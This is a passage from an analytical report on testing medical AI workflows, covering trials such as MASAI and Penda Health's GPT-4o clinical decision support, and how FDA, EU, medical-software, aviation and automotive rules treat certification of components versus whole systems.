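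Some tools have no combiner at the point of diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in 900 people with diabetes of a system that screened for eye disease without a specialist checking the images. The second stage had nothing to add because there was no reader to influence. The system detected 87.2% of the people with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity).

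### A knee scan with the right answers at every stage

As a middle option between testing a step alone and running a trial, a tester can change one step and measure the effect on the workflow's final number. This requires a dataset with correct answers for every stage, which few datasets have. Stanford's 2022 SKM-TEA dataset of knee scans was built for this kind of test.

An MRI scanner records raw measurements, and software reconstructs images from them. To shorten the scan, a hospital can take fewer measurements and have a machine-learning model fill in the rest. A second model outlines the cartilage and the meniscus, the pad between the bones. Software then calculates T2, a time in milliseconds that is sensitive to tissue degeneration. *SKM-TEA* (Desai, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) provides the raw data, images, hand-drawn outlines and labelled abnormalities for 155 patients.

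They tried several ways of reconstructing the two images that each scan produces. One used a separate model for each image, and another used a single model for the pair. With about a sixth of the usual measurements, the two did as follows:

| | Separate models | One joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality, first and second image (decibels, higher is better) | 35.0 and 34.5 | 35.0 and 34.2 |
| Average T2 error, kneecap cartilage | 0.56 ms | 1.69 ms |
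| Average T2 error, meniscus | 2.48 ms | 1.31 ms |

The image scores are almost the same, but the joint model's T2 error was three times as large for the kneecap cartilage and about half as large for the meniscus, where normal values are only 10 to 15 ms. A hospital that chose by image score could easily pick the wrong model for its purpose. A likely reason for this difference between image scores and T2 errors is that T2 depends on the ratio between the two images, while the quality score rates each image separately.

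Across all the models, the correlation with T2 error was never stronger than 0.52 for image quality or 0.4 for the usual scores of how well a model outlines tissue. Desai and colleagues call these correlations very weak. That overstates the weakness of 0.52, but even a correlation of 0.52 leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. The fourth premise fails here, in a workflow with no language model and no free text.

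The published comparisons still changed one step at a time. They tested reconstruction models with hand-drawn outlines, and outlining models on the scanner's own images. They therefore don't show how well an outlining model works on an imperfect reconstruction, although anyone could use the dataset to test this. Desai explains in *A Paradigm Shift in ML Validation* that such datasets are rare because hospitals seldom publish their workflows, each hospital works differently, and labels for every stage are expensive.

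### Computer-aided mammography

In breast screening, the third stage came long after the product was introduced. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram so that the radiologist looks at them again. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998 based on software tests and small reader studies. Medicare was paying for it by 2002, and in 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. According to MDedge's *Computer-aided detection cut mammogram accuracy*, the physician Joshua Fenton and colleagues believed that it came into wide use with only "tentative" evidence of benefit, partly because of the approval and the insurance payments.

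A 2003 reader study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, shows how promising such evidence could look. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms that screening had originally passed as clear, including 31 from women whose cancer appeared before their next screening. With the software, the radiologists spotted the cancer in 42.1% of their readings of those 31 mammograms, up from 32.2%. They also recalled women without cancer in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%. In total, there were 58 more correct readings of the cancer cases and 118 more false alarms, a trade-off many people would accept.

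But a quarter of those mammograms came from women with cancer, whereas real screening finds about five cancers per 1,000 women. If the study's rates held in real screening, the software would help find one more cancer and cause about 140 more needless recalls for every 2,000 women screened. These estimates are rough because the cancers in the study were unusually hard to see. The software also marked 73 of the 89 cancer-free cases, and in real screening a radiologist would have to dismiss nearly every mark.

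Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied computer-aided detection in clinical practice, using records of more than 222,000 women screened at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that specificity was 87.2% with the software and 90.2% without it, which means 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by 19.7% with the software, and the rate of cancer detection did not change.

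The study had clear weaknesses. It did not randomise the women, and only seven of the 43 facilities used the software. Radiologists new to the software might also have reacted to too many marks at first. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* reported a mixed reception. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues argued in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2008) that the software would become increasingly important if its designers paid more attention to certain problems.

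A larger study in 2011 addressed some of these objections. It covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, 25 of which had used the software for an average of 27.5 months. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity at those 25 fell only from 91.9% to 91.4% after they adopted the software, but sensitivity still did not rise. Most of the harm Fenton found may therefore have been limited to a few facilities or caused by inexperience. The lack of benefit is harder to explain this way, and a third large study, by Lehman and colleagues in 2015, also found no gain in accuracy.

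None of this contradicts the tests of the software, which marked some cancers that radiologists had missed. But those tests could not establish that radiologists would consistently pick out the right marks from all the others in daily practice.

### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which began in Sweden in April 2021, enrolled 105,934 women and randomly assigned them to one of two complete screening pathways. In the standard pathway, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas.

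Sánchez summarises its three main reports. An early analysis of 80,033 women was mostly a safety check. The difference in cancers found, 6.1 against 5.1 per 1,000, was not quite statistically significant, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. In the full trial, the AI pathway reduced the number of readings by 44%. The third report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), covers interval cancers, which screening misses and which come to light before the next round or within two years.

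| | AI pathway | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether the AI pathway missed more cancers. The researchers decided in advance to accept the pathway if they could rule out a rise in interval cancers of more than 20%. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the pathway narrowly passed. With only about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial therefore doesn't establish the 12% reduction that Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reports.

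The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because it rises when screening finds more cancers even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI pathway it is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. The AI pathway found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so, apart from chance, the remaining 1.2 per 1,000 would be cancers that had not yet surfaced in the standard group. Some of these might have turned up later at a more dangerous stage. Others might never have caused harm, and detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

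Even so, this is much better evidence than the older software had. It covers the program, the rule for assigning readings and the radiologists' responses together in ordinary screening, so nobody can separate their effects. Radiologists may have found more cancers because of the marks, because a score of 10 put them on alert, or because they had fewer mammograms to read.

Using the same program at a different point would create a different workflow. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* contrasts MASAI with a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. MASAI's results don't show how well that arrangement works.

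### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever they move on from an important field of the medical record. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern or red for a safety-critical one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

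Penda had audited 100 cases from an earlier version and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). At that rate, an audit of about 100 cases would have roughly a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding none, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards. Clinicians did not reliably catch the harmful recommendations either, since 67 of the 115 reached the final notes.

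Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a redesigned version over almost 40,000 visits. Penda randomly gave it to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and 108 outside physicians rated notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had the tool. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff helped write the paper.

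Penda's staff had tested the tool extensively before release, but live use still exposed problems. When many clinicians used it at once, its answers came too slowly to be useful. Clinicians were also ignoring it. Penda ran the tool silently for the control group, which let it count how many visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved. At first the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts made almost no difference.

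Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who did not. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. Penda was still adjusting the prompts in that first month, so the improvement can't all be attributed to coaching. But the model was GPT-4o throughout, and testing its answers alone would not have predicted a threefold difference.

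One infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died in the first month. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a new respiratory assessment, which a test of the model's step alone would have counted as a success. But at that time the alerts did not always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

### Fewer errors, but are patients healthier?

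Having fewer errors in the notes does not necessarily mean patients are healthier. The tool encouraged clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% when GPT-4.1 rated the notes, compared with 12.7% when physicians did. Korom and colleagues suggest that the larger reduction may be because a language model had already assessed the same notes during the visit.

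Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients have no recorded answer. Patients' reports can also mislead. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had been given the medicines they wanted.

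*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports a trial at Penda with patients' health as the main outcome. The trial randomised 103 clinicians and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it.

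After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, and another contributed 329 with it and 24 without. Because of this reversal, the result is weak evidence of a benefit, although it also makes a large benefit or a large harm unlikely.

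Intermediate results again looked better. In a sample of 2,000 visits, clinicians with the tool had 1.7 times higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and the result for treatment plans was about the same. Reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5%, and reviewers considered their response to it unjustified in 71.6%. There were no added incentives to use the tool, unlike in the earlier study. The two studies therefore tested nearly the same software with different efforts to encourage its use, and the fifth premise may explain part of the gap between their results.

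GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, and a newer one would probably give better advice. But most of the advice at Penda was already sound, so a better model might add little until clinicians act on more of it.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in China that used a chatbot earlier in the pathway. Patients described their problem to the chatbot, which wrote a report for the specialist they were about to see. Among 2,069 patients at two hospitals, consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for those who used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes for those who did not use it. Specialists rated the coordination of care at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 1.7 in the control group, but this was a weak comparison because the control group's reports gave only the patient's age and sex.

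In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, patients left out symptoms and then had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions themselves. In this trial, a specialist could ask about anything missing, so losing the same information might do less harm. The trial did not measure the patients' health, though, so it can't show whether specialists missed anything in the shorter consultations.

### What a trial certifies

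If a slow network, a misleading alert and a tired clinician combine to harm patients, a trial's result includes that harm even if nobody understands what caused it. But the result applies only to the arrangement tested. MASAI tested version 1.7 of one program with Swedish radiologists, and the Penda trial tested GPT-4o as it was in May 2025, in one network of clinics with unusually good digital records and regular audits.

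Rare harms can go undetected even in a large trial. Reviewers linked no serious adverse event at Penda to the tool. But even if none of the 4,693 patients in the AI group suffered a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as one in about 1,570, by the same calculation that gives 299 clean runs for 99% reliability. At that rate, Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year would result in about 255 harmed patients.

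Modest benefits are just as hard to detect. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They would have needed nearly 60,000 patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1.6%, with the same allowances for clustering and dropout. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

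The people in a workflow also keep changing after a trial ends. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so something else may have caused the drop. If doctors do lose skill this way, a short trial will overstate how well they will later catch the AI's mistakes.

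### Taking a result to another hospital

Few hospitals can repeat a trial on 100,000 women, so most must decide whether an existing trial's result applies to them. Tests of the separate steps are much more useful for this than for certifying a new workflow, because the trial has already measured how the steps' results relate to the final outcome.

Suppose a trial like MASAI shows that a pathway finds 90% of the cancers that score 10 and 60% of the others. (These two figures are invented.) If 87% of cancers score 10, the pathway finds

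$$0.87 \times 0.90 + 0.13 \times 0.60 \approx 86\%$$

of them. A hospital with different scanners can run the program on its own stored mammograms. If only 60% of its known cancers score 10, the same calculation gives 78%. The hospital has then learned of a likely eight-point loss without involving a single new patient. The calculation assumes that its radiologists do as well at each score as those in the trial did, which a small reader study could check.

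The same method helps with a new version of the program. On stored Norwegian cases, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version in MASAI. The two versions gave the top score to almost the same share of interval cancers, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The new version would therefore send more of the cancers found at screening to a second reading, but no more of the interval cancers, which screening already tends to miss.

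Desai and colleagues similarly advise anyone who trains a model on their *SKM-TEA* scans, which all came from one hospital and one manufacturer's scanners, to test it on local data before using it. Other researchers now use *SKM-TEA* to test models trained on different data. *Self-Auditing Residual Drifting for Pathology-Preserving Accelerated Knee MRI* (2026) describes a reconstruction model trained on another collection of knee scans. The researchers tested the model on *SKM-TEA*, which contains a different type of scan, before and after further training.

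Sometimes a poor result on a single step is enough to rule out the transfer, whatever trials elsewhere have found. Sánchez reports that a sepsis prediction model already used in hospitals scored only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A good match is weaker evidence than a bad one. The hospital also has to check that the trial's comparison is relevant to it. If only one radiologist already reads each mammogram, for instance, the AI can't save a second reading. Testing on stored cases would not have revealed Penda's slow responses, which depended on how many clinicians were using the tool at once. A hospital can find such faults by first running the tool silently alongside normal care, as Penda did for its control group. This shows how fast the answers arrive and how often alerts would appear, but the hospital can measure how staff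 respond to the alerts only after it switches the display on.

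## What certifying bodies require of parts and of wholes

Regulators mostly approve products, but hospitals often build a workflow out of several products. If one company sells the whole workflow, US and European rules usually require that company to show that the parts work together. If a hospital connects the parts itself, it is much less clear who has to test the result, especially in the United States.

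### Software that marks scans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to requiring a test of a whole workflow for software that marks possible abnormalities on scans. Its recommendations for clearing such software separate stand-alone tests, which are step tests, from clinical tests with the people who read the scans. For some products, including those that look for breast cancer on mammograms, a regulation requires evidence that the software improves readers' performance.

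According to FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a reader's performance with detection software may depend on when the marks appear, what they look like, how many there are and whether the reader knows what the software is looking for. A stand-alone test of the software can't measure these effects. FDA lists a field test in a working clinic as one option, but accepts that it may need too many patients when a disease is rare. Reader studies are cheaper, but the history of computer-aided mammography gives reason to be cautious about relying on them.

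In 2021, FDA and the Canadian and British regulators also published ten broader guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that developers should focus on how well the person and the model perform as a team, not just on the model in isolation. This addresses the fifth premise, but it has no legal force, and it concerns one model and its user, not several models in sequence.

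Neither set of recommendations for detection software covers triage software, which moves urgent scans up the queue. Makers have typically supported triage tools with data on their stand-alone accuracy and how long they take to send an alert. A buyer therefore can't assume that a cleared imaging tool has been through a reader study.

### One product with several functions

The FDA often reviews only some of a product's functions. Its *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) defines a function as a distinct purpose, so a product that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions. If only the analysis needs review, the FDA considers the other two only where they could harm the analysis, or where the maker claims in the labelling that they improve it.

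The maker has to work out which functions matter. FDA suggests asking, for example, whether an unreviewed function supplies data for a critical calculation, or whether the two functions share memory or a screen. In one of its examples, an app detects skin cancer in photographs from a phone's camera. FDA doesn't review the camera, but it evaluates how the app performed in tests that used the camera. This is a sensible way to meet the first premise, because the test inputs come from the same equipment that will supply them in actual use.

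FDA also recommends keeping the reviewed function as separate as possible from the rest, much like the partitioning Rushby describes for aircraft computers. Separation makes the review easier, but it doesn't help when one function needs the other's output. A cleared product "may include functionality that FDA has not assessed". FDA intends to disclose this in its summary of the decision, where a buyer could easily miss it.

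If a company sold the chest-pain workflow as one product, the summariser would clearly supply data for a critical calculation, so the company would have to consider the summariser's effect on the diagnosis tool and test the tool on real summaries.

### Devices from different makers

FDA's *Design Considerations and Pre-market Submission Recommendations for Interoperable Medical Devices* (2017) covers devices that exchange data and use what they receive. It includes a fault very like the chest-pain one, in which one device sends a patient's weight in kilograms and the next reads it as pounds. A device that calculated a dose by weight would then treat an 80-kilogram patient as if they weighed 36 kilograms, even though each device could pass its own test.

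FDA recommends that makers test the connection between devices, including with corrupted data and values outside the agreed range. If a device is meant to work with many others, the maker can test it against the written specification and with a few representative devices. FDA also recommends that makers publish what the connection requires and which safety measures they leave to whoever installs the device.

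FDA holds system integrators responsible for the safe and effective operation of their systems, and expects them to analyse the risks and validate the result. It also describes the risk of connecting devices as shared among hospitals, patients and manufacturers. This is realistic, since no manufacturer can foresee every connection. But FDA's guidance documents are recommendations, and sharing the risk can easily leave nobody with a firm duty to test the whole system.

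### Decision support that FDA does not regulate

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from FDA's control. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), such software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing their judgment.
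4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

FDA revised its interpretation twice in January 2026. The main change concerns software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. FDA still treats such software as failing the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) describes this change as part of a push for deregulation.

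One example is software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary with a specific diagnosis, for a professional to review and finalise. FDA will not regulate this software unless it also analyses the image.

Judging by its own examples, the FDA would probably review the diagnosis tool in the chest-pain workflow but not the summariser that removes normal findings. It lists patient summaries among the software it does not regulate. Its examples of regulated software include a program that uses ECG reports and cardiac blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack, because the decision is urgent.

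FDA recommends that software meet the fourth criterion by displaying a notice when inputs are missing or unexpected, and by basing its recommendations on inputs that omit nothing material. A diagnosis tool that displayed "no troponin result received" would have given the physician a good reason to open the full notes. However, FDA's advice is for developers who want their software to stay outside FDA regulation, which isn't possible for an urgent diagnosis tool.

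The fourth criterion also relies on the combiner. FDA recognises automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, and expects it to be worse when time is short, so it continues to regulate urgent uses. For other uses, it mainly asks developers to supply the information a physician would need for an independent review, and adds that some may have to test usability. Supplying this information does not ensure that physicians carry out the review. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had the right answer usually abandoned it when they thought a displayed source supported a wrong one.

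In the same month, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The agency's decision-support guidance still links to the international version of that document, so developers may keep using that version.

### The European rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, if a manufacturer intends a device for use with other devices or equipment, the whole combination, including the connections, must be safe and must not impair the devices' specified performance. The rule covers combinations that the manufacturer intends, so it gives less protection when a hospital later creates a new combination.

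A company can also assemble a system from devices that already carry the CE mark, which shows conformity with EU law. If the combination is compatible with each device's intended purpose, the company doesn't need a new assessment of the whole. It has to declare that it checked whether the devices work together, following their makers' instructions, and that it monitored and validated its own work. If the system includes a device without the CE mark, or uses devices in a way that conflicts with their original purposes, the whole system legally counts as a new device and the company takes on a manufacturer's full duties.

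The lighter procedure depends heavily on the instructions. A compatibility check would catch the fault if the chest-pain tool's instructions specified notes that include normal findings, but the summaries would pass if the instructions required only "clinical notes in text form".

The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

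One postponed duty, which is close to the first premise, requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system and controls its input data to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A hospital that gave machine-written summaries to a tool built for full notes would have to consider whether the summaries meet this requirement. Another duty requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical help it needs from them. This could help with the second premise, because a supplier has to explain its component to the company that builds on it.

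### Unit, integration and system tests

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, has explicit rules for testing parts and wholes. The FDA recognises it, and manufacturers commonly use it in Europe too. It divides software into units, larger items built from those units, and the complete software system. It also sorts software into three safety classes by the harm a failure could cause. A class A failure can't cause unacceptable harm, a class B failure could cause non-serious injury, and a class C failure could cause death or serious injury.

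For classes B and C, a maker must verify each unit, test the units as it joins them, and then test the complete software. For class A, it must only test the complete software. The integration tests matter most here because they check whether the joined units exchange data correctly and handle abnormal conditions.

Even the system test is narrower than an end-to-end test of a workflow, because it checks the software against its written requirements and doesn't include the physician. The standard also leaves validation of the finished device to other rules.

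A test against requirements can't find a mistake in the requirements, and in aviation these mistakes seem to be the main problem. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) concludes from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. Both chest-pain tools also met their requirements. An integration test would have caught their fault only if somebody had written down what a blank should mean or had checked the final diagnoses.

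IEC 62304 also covers "software of unknown provenance", which includes components that somebody else wrote without the necessary records. The device maker must specify what it needs such a component to do and review any published list of the component's known faults. These requirements suit an operating system or a database. It is much harder to specify what a general language model must do with free text, and no list of its faults is likely to be complete.

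### A workflow that a hospital assembles

Suppose a hospital has a cleared triage tool that flags head scans with signs of a possible stroke. It adds a summariser for the patient's record, which FDA does not regulate. A general language model then reads the flag and the summary and recommends whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. A physician signs the decision. Whether anyone has to test the assembly depends largely on who put it together:

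| Rules | A company sells the assembly | The hospital connects the tools itself |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | The company must test it | Nobody clearly must |
| EU device rules | The company must test it | The hospital must, if it has made a device |
| EU AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply | The company must test it | The hospital probably must |

In the United States, it is fairly clear that the company would need FDA to review the function that advises on a stroke transfer, and would also have to address the summariser's effect on that function. FDA lists software that gives such advice using a radiologist's findings and other patient information among the functions it regulates, and the summariser supplies some of the function's input.

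When the hospital connects the tools, each supplier has good reason to think testing the whole is somebody else's job. The triage tool's maker tested its own product for the uses it foresaw. The summariser's maker had no FDA test to pass, and the language model's developer never offered the model for stroke decisions. FDA's guidance on connected devices would make the hospital responsible as the system integrator, but the guidance isn't binding.

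FDA's registration rules also exempt licensed practitioners who make a device solely for use in their own practice. It is unclear how far this exemption extends to a hospital whose software staff build a tool for hundreds of physicians. After an injury, a court might hold the hospital or the physician liable. That risk gives them a reason to test the workflow but doesn't establish what the test should be.

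In the EU, a hospital that makes a device for its own patients can skip the CE mark and much of the formal procedure. The device still has to meet the general safety requirements, including the rule on combinations, and the hospital has to justify why no equivalent product on the market would be suitable. Software that automatically passes the flag and the summary to the language model, for a stated medical purpose, would probably count as a device. If a physician instead copies the summary into a chatbot by hand, the hospital has probably not made a device, so it is unclear whether anyone has to test the handover, even though the risk to the patient is the same.

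Under the AI Act, an organisation that gives a general AI system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider and must test it. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk purpose, and the duties for listed purposes start in December 2027, the earlier of the two start dates. Lawyers could still dispute whether advice about a transfer counts as triage.

### When one step changes

Since 2022, US law has let a device maker agree on future changes with FDA in a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each change, such as retraining a model on new data, along with its risks, how the maker will test it, and what results are acceptable. Once FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a provider planned and assessed at the start.

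When device makers write a plan for future changes, the FDA asks them to consider how each change affects the device's other functions and what combined effect several changes have. But each plan covers only one device, so a change the plan allows can still disrupt a workflow that the maker didn't know about.

Suppose a plan allows any new version of the stroke tool that finds at least 90% of strokes and clears at least 90% of healthy scans. Of 2,000 scans, 100 show a stroke. The old version flags 90 of these and raises 95 false alarms. The new version flags the same 90 but raises 190 false alarms, which the plan permits. The share of flags that are correct falls from 49% to 32%. Physicians may start to ignore the flags, and the language model receives about 50% more flagged cases, most of them healthy.

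When a maker updates an unreviewed function in the same product as a reviewed one, FDA expects it to assess whether the update could significantly affect the reviewed function. If the effect could be harmful, the maker may need to apply again. This expectation doesn't cover a summariser from another company, whose maker may not know that another program reads the summaries. The developer of a general language model may replace it on a schedule unrelated to medicine. The hospital may be the only party able to see all three updates.

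An upgrade needs a test even if the new version is better on its own. Rushby uses "monotonicity" to mean that replacing a component with a better one never weakens the system. Special aircraft architectures can aim for this property, but nothing in the chest-pain workflow provides it. A better summariser that followed its instructions more strictly might leave out even more normal findings.

### Aircraft

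According to Rushby's *Compositional Certification*, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It has some arrangements for software components, but the first certification is always of a complete system, and the FAA reserves the right to look inside each component. Rushby's reason is that components can interact unexpectedly, as Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks did. In another incident, false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched caused the slats on the front of the wings to retract during take-off.

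Requirements for the parts start from a goal for the whole. For a catastrophic failure, engineers use a limit of about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, and Rushby shows where this could come from. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about $10^7$ hours in total. Each has ten systems, and each system could fail catastrophically in ten ways. At the limit, the expected number of such failures over the life of the fleet is

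$$10^7 \times 100 \times 10^{-9} = 1$$

The sum holds whether or not the failures are independent, but only if someone has listed all 100 of them, including those that arise between systems.

Two documents give limited credit for work on parts. FAA circular AC 20-148 lets a supplier carry evidence about reusable software, such as an operating system, from one aircraft's certification to another's, but it doesn't certify the software in isolation. DO-297, an industry guideline, covers computers that several aircraft functions share. According to Rushby's summary, developers must show that partitioning is reliable and that each function works both alone and with all the other software running.

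In aviation, the aircraft maker is also responsible for integrating the parts. Rushby credits some of the industry's safety record to makers such as Boeing and Airbus working closely with their suppliers, which makes problems between two systems less likely to be missed. In the hospital's stroke workflow, nobody integrates the parts unless the hospital does. Certifying the whole does not guarantee safety either, since the 737 MAX was certified before its two fatal crashes.

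### Cars, and the case for approving parts

Suppliers of car parts often don't know which vehicle a part will go into. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, therefore allows them to develop a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle and the safety requirements the part will have to meet. The company that installs the part must check those assumptions. If one is false, the companies have to change the part or the vehicle, or show that the mismatch does no harm.

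The argument for certifying components separately is mainly about cost. Graydon and Bate observe in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts* that in safety-critical systems, producing and checking the evidence for certification costs far more than writing the software. DO-178B, a long-standing guideline for aircraft software, has 66 objectives for the most critical programs. Reusing a program saves little if the developer has to produce all that evidence again. If an assessor could check the evidence once, each later buyer would need to examine only what is new. Small companies could then sell a single well-tested component, and buyers could replace one part without starting certification again.

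Graydon and Bate want this saving but doubt that stated assumptions can secure it. In one of their examples, software that estimates the fuel level in a heavy vehicle is guaranteed to be accurate as long as the sensors supply accurate and timely data. A wrong estimate can be dangerous, though not obviously so, because the driver may run out of fuel and some heavy vehicles are hard to control without engine power. A supplier who sees only the software can't identify this danger, so the software's safety requirements are "guesses about what might be required".

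Developers also can't list every assumption their software depends on. The fuel software might assume a certain tank shape, or a sensor that doesn't work with liquefied gas. Graydon and Bate would therefore let a developer reuse safety evidence only if the assumed safety requirement meets the real one, the stated assumptions hold, and an analysis of the new system finds nothing else that undermines the evidence. The third condition means someone still has to study the whole system. Some tests need repeating even when the source code hasn't changed, for instance after a developer prepares the program for a different processor.

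For instance, the makers of the chest-pain tool might never have imagined notes without normal findings, in which case no list of their assumptions would have mentioned such notes.

The cost argument is also weaker for many AI workflows than for aircraft. A hospital that already has 299 representative stored cases with known outcomes can run them through its models very cheaply. Testing the physicians costs more, but approving the models separately wouldn't avoid that expense.
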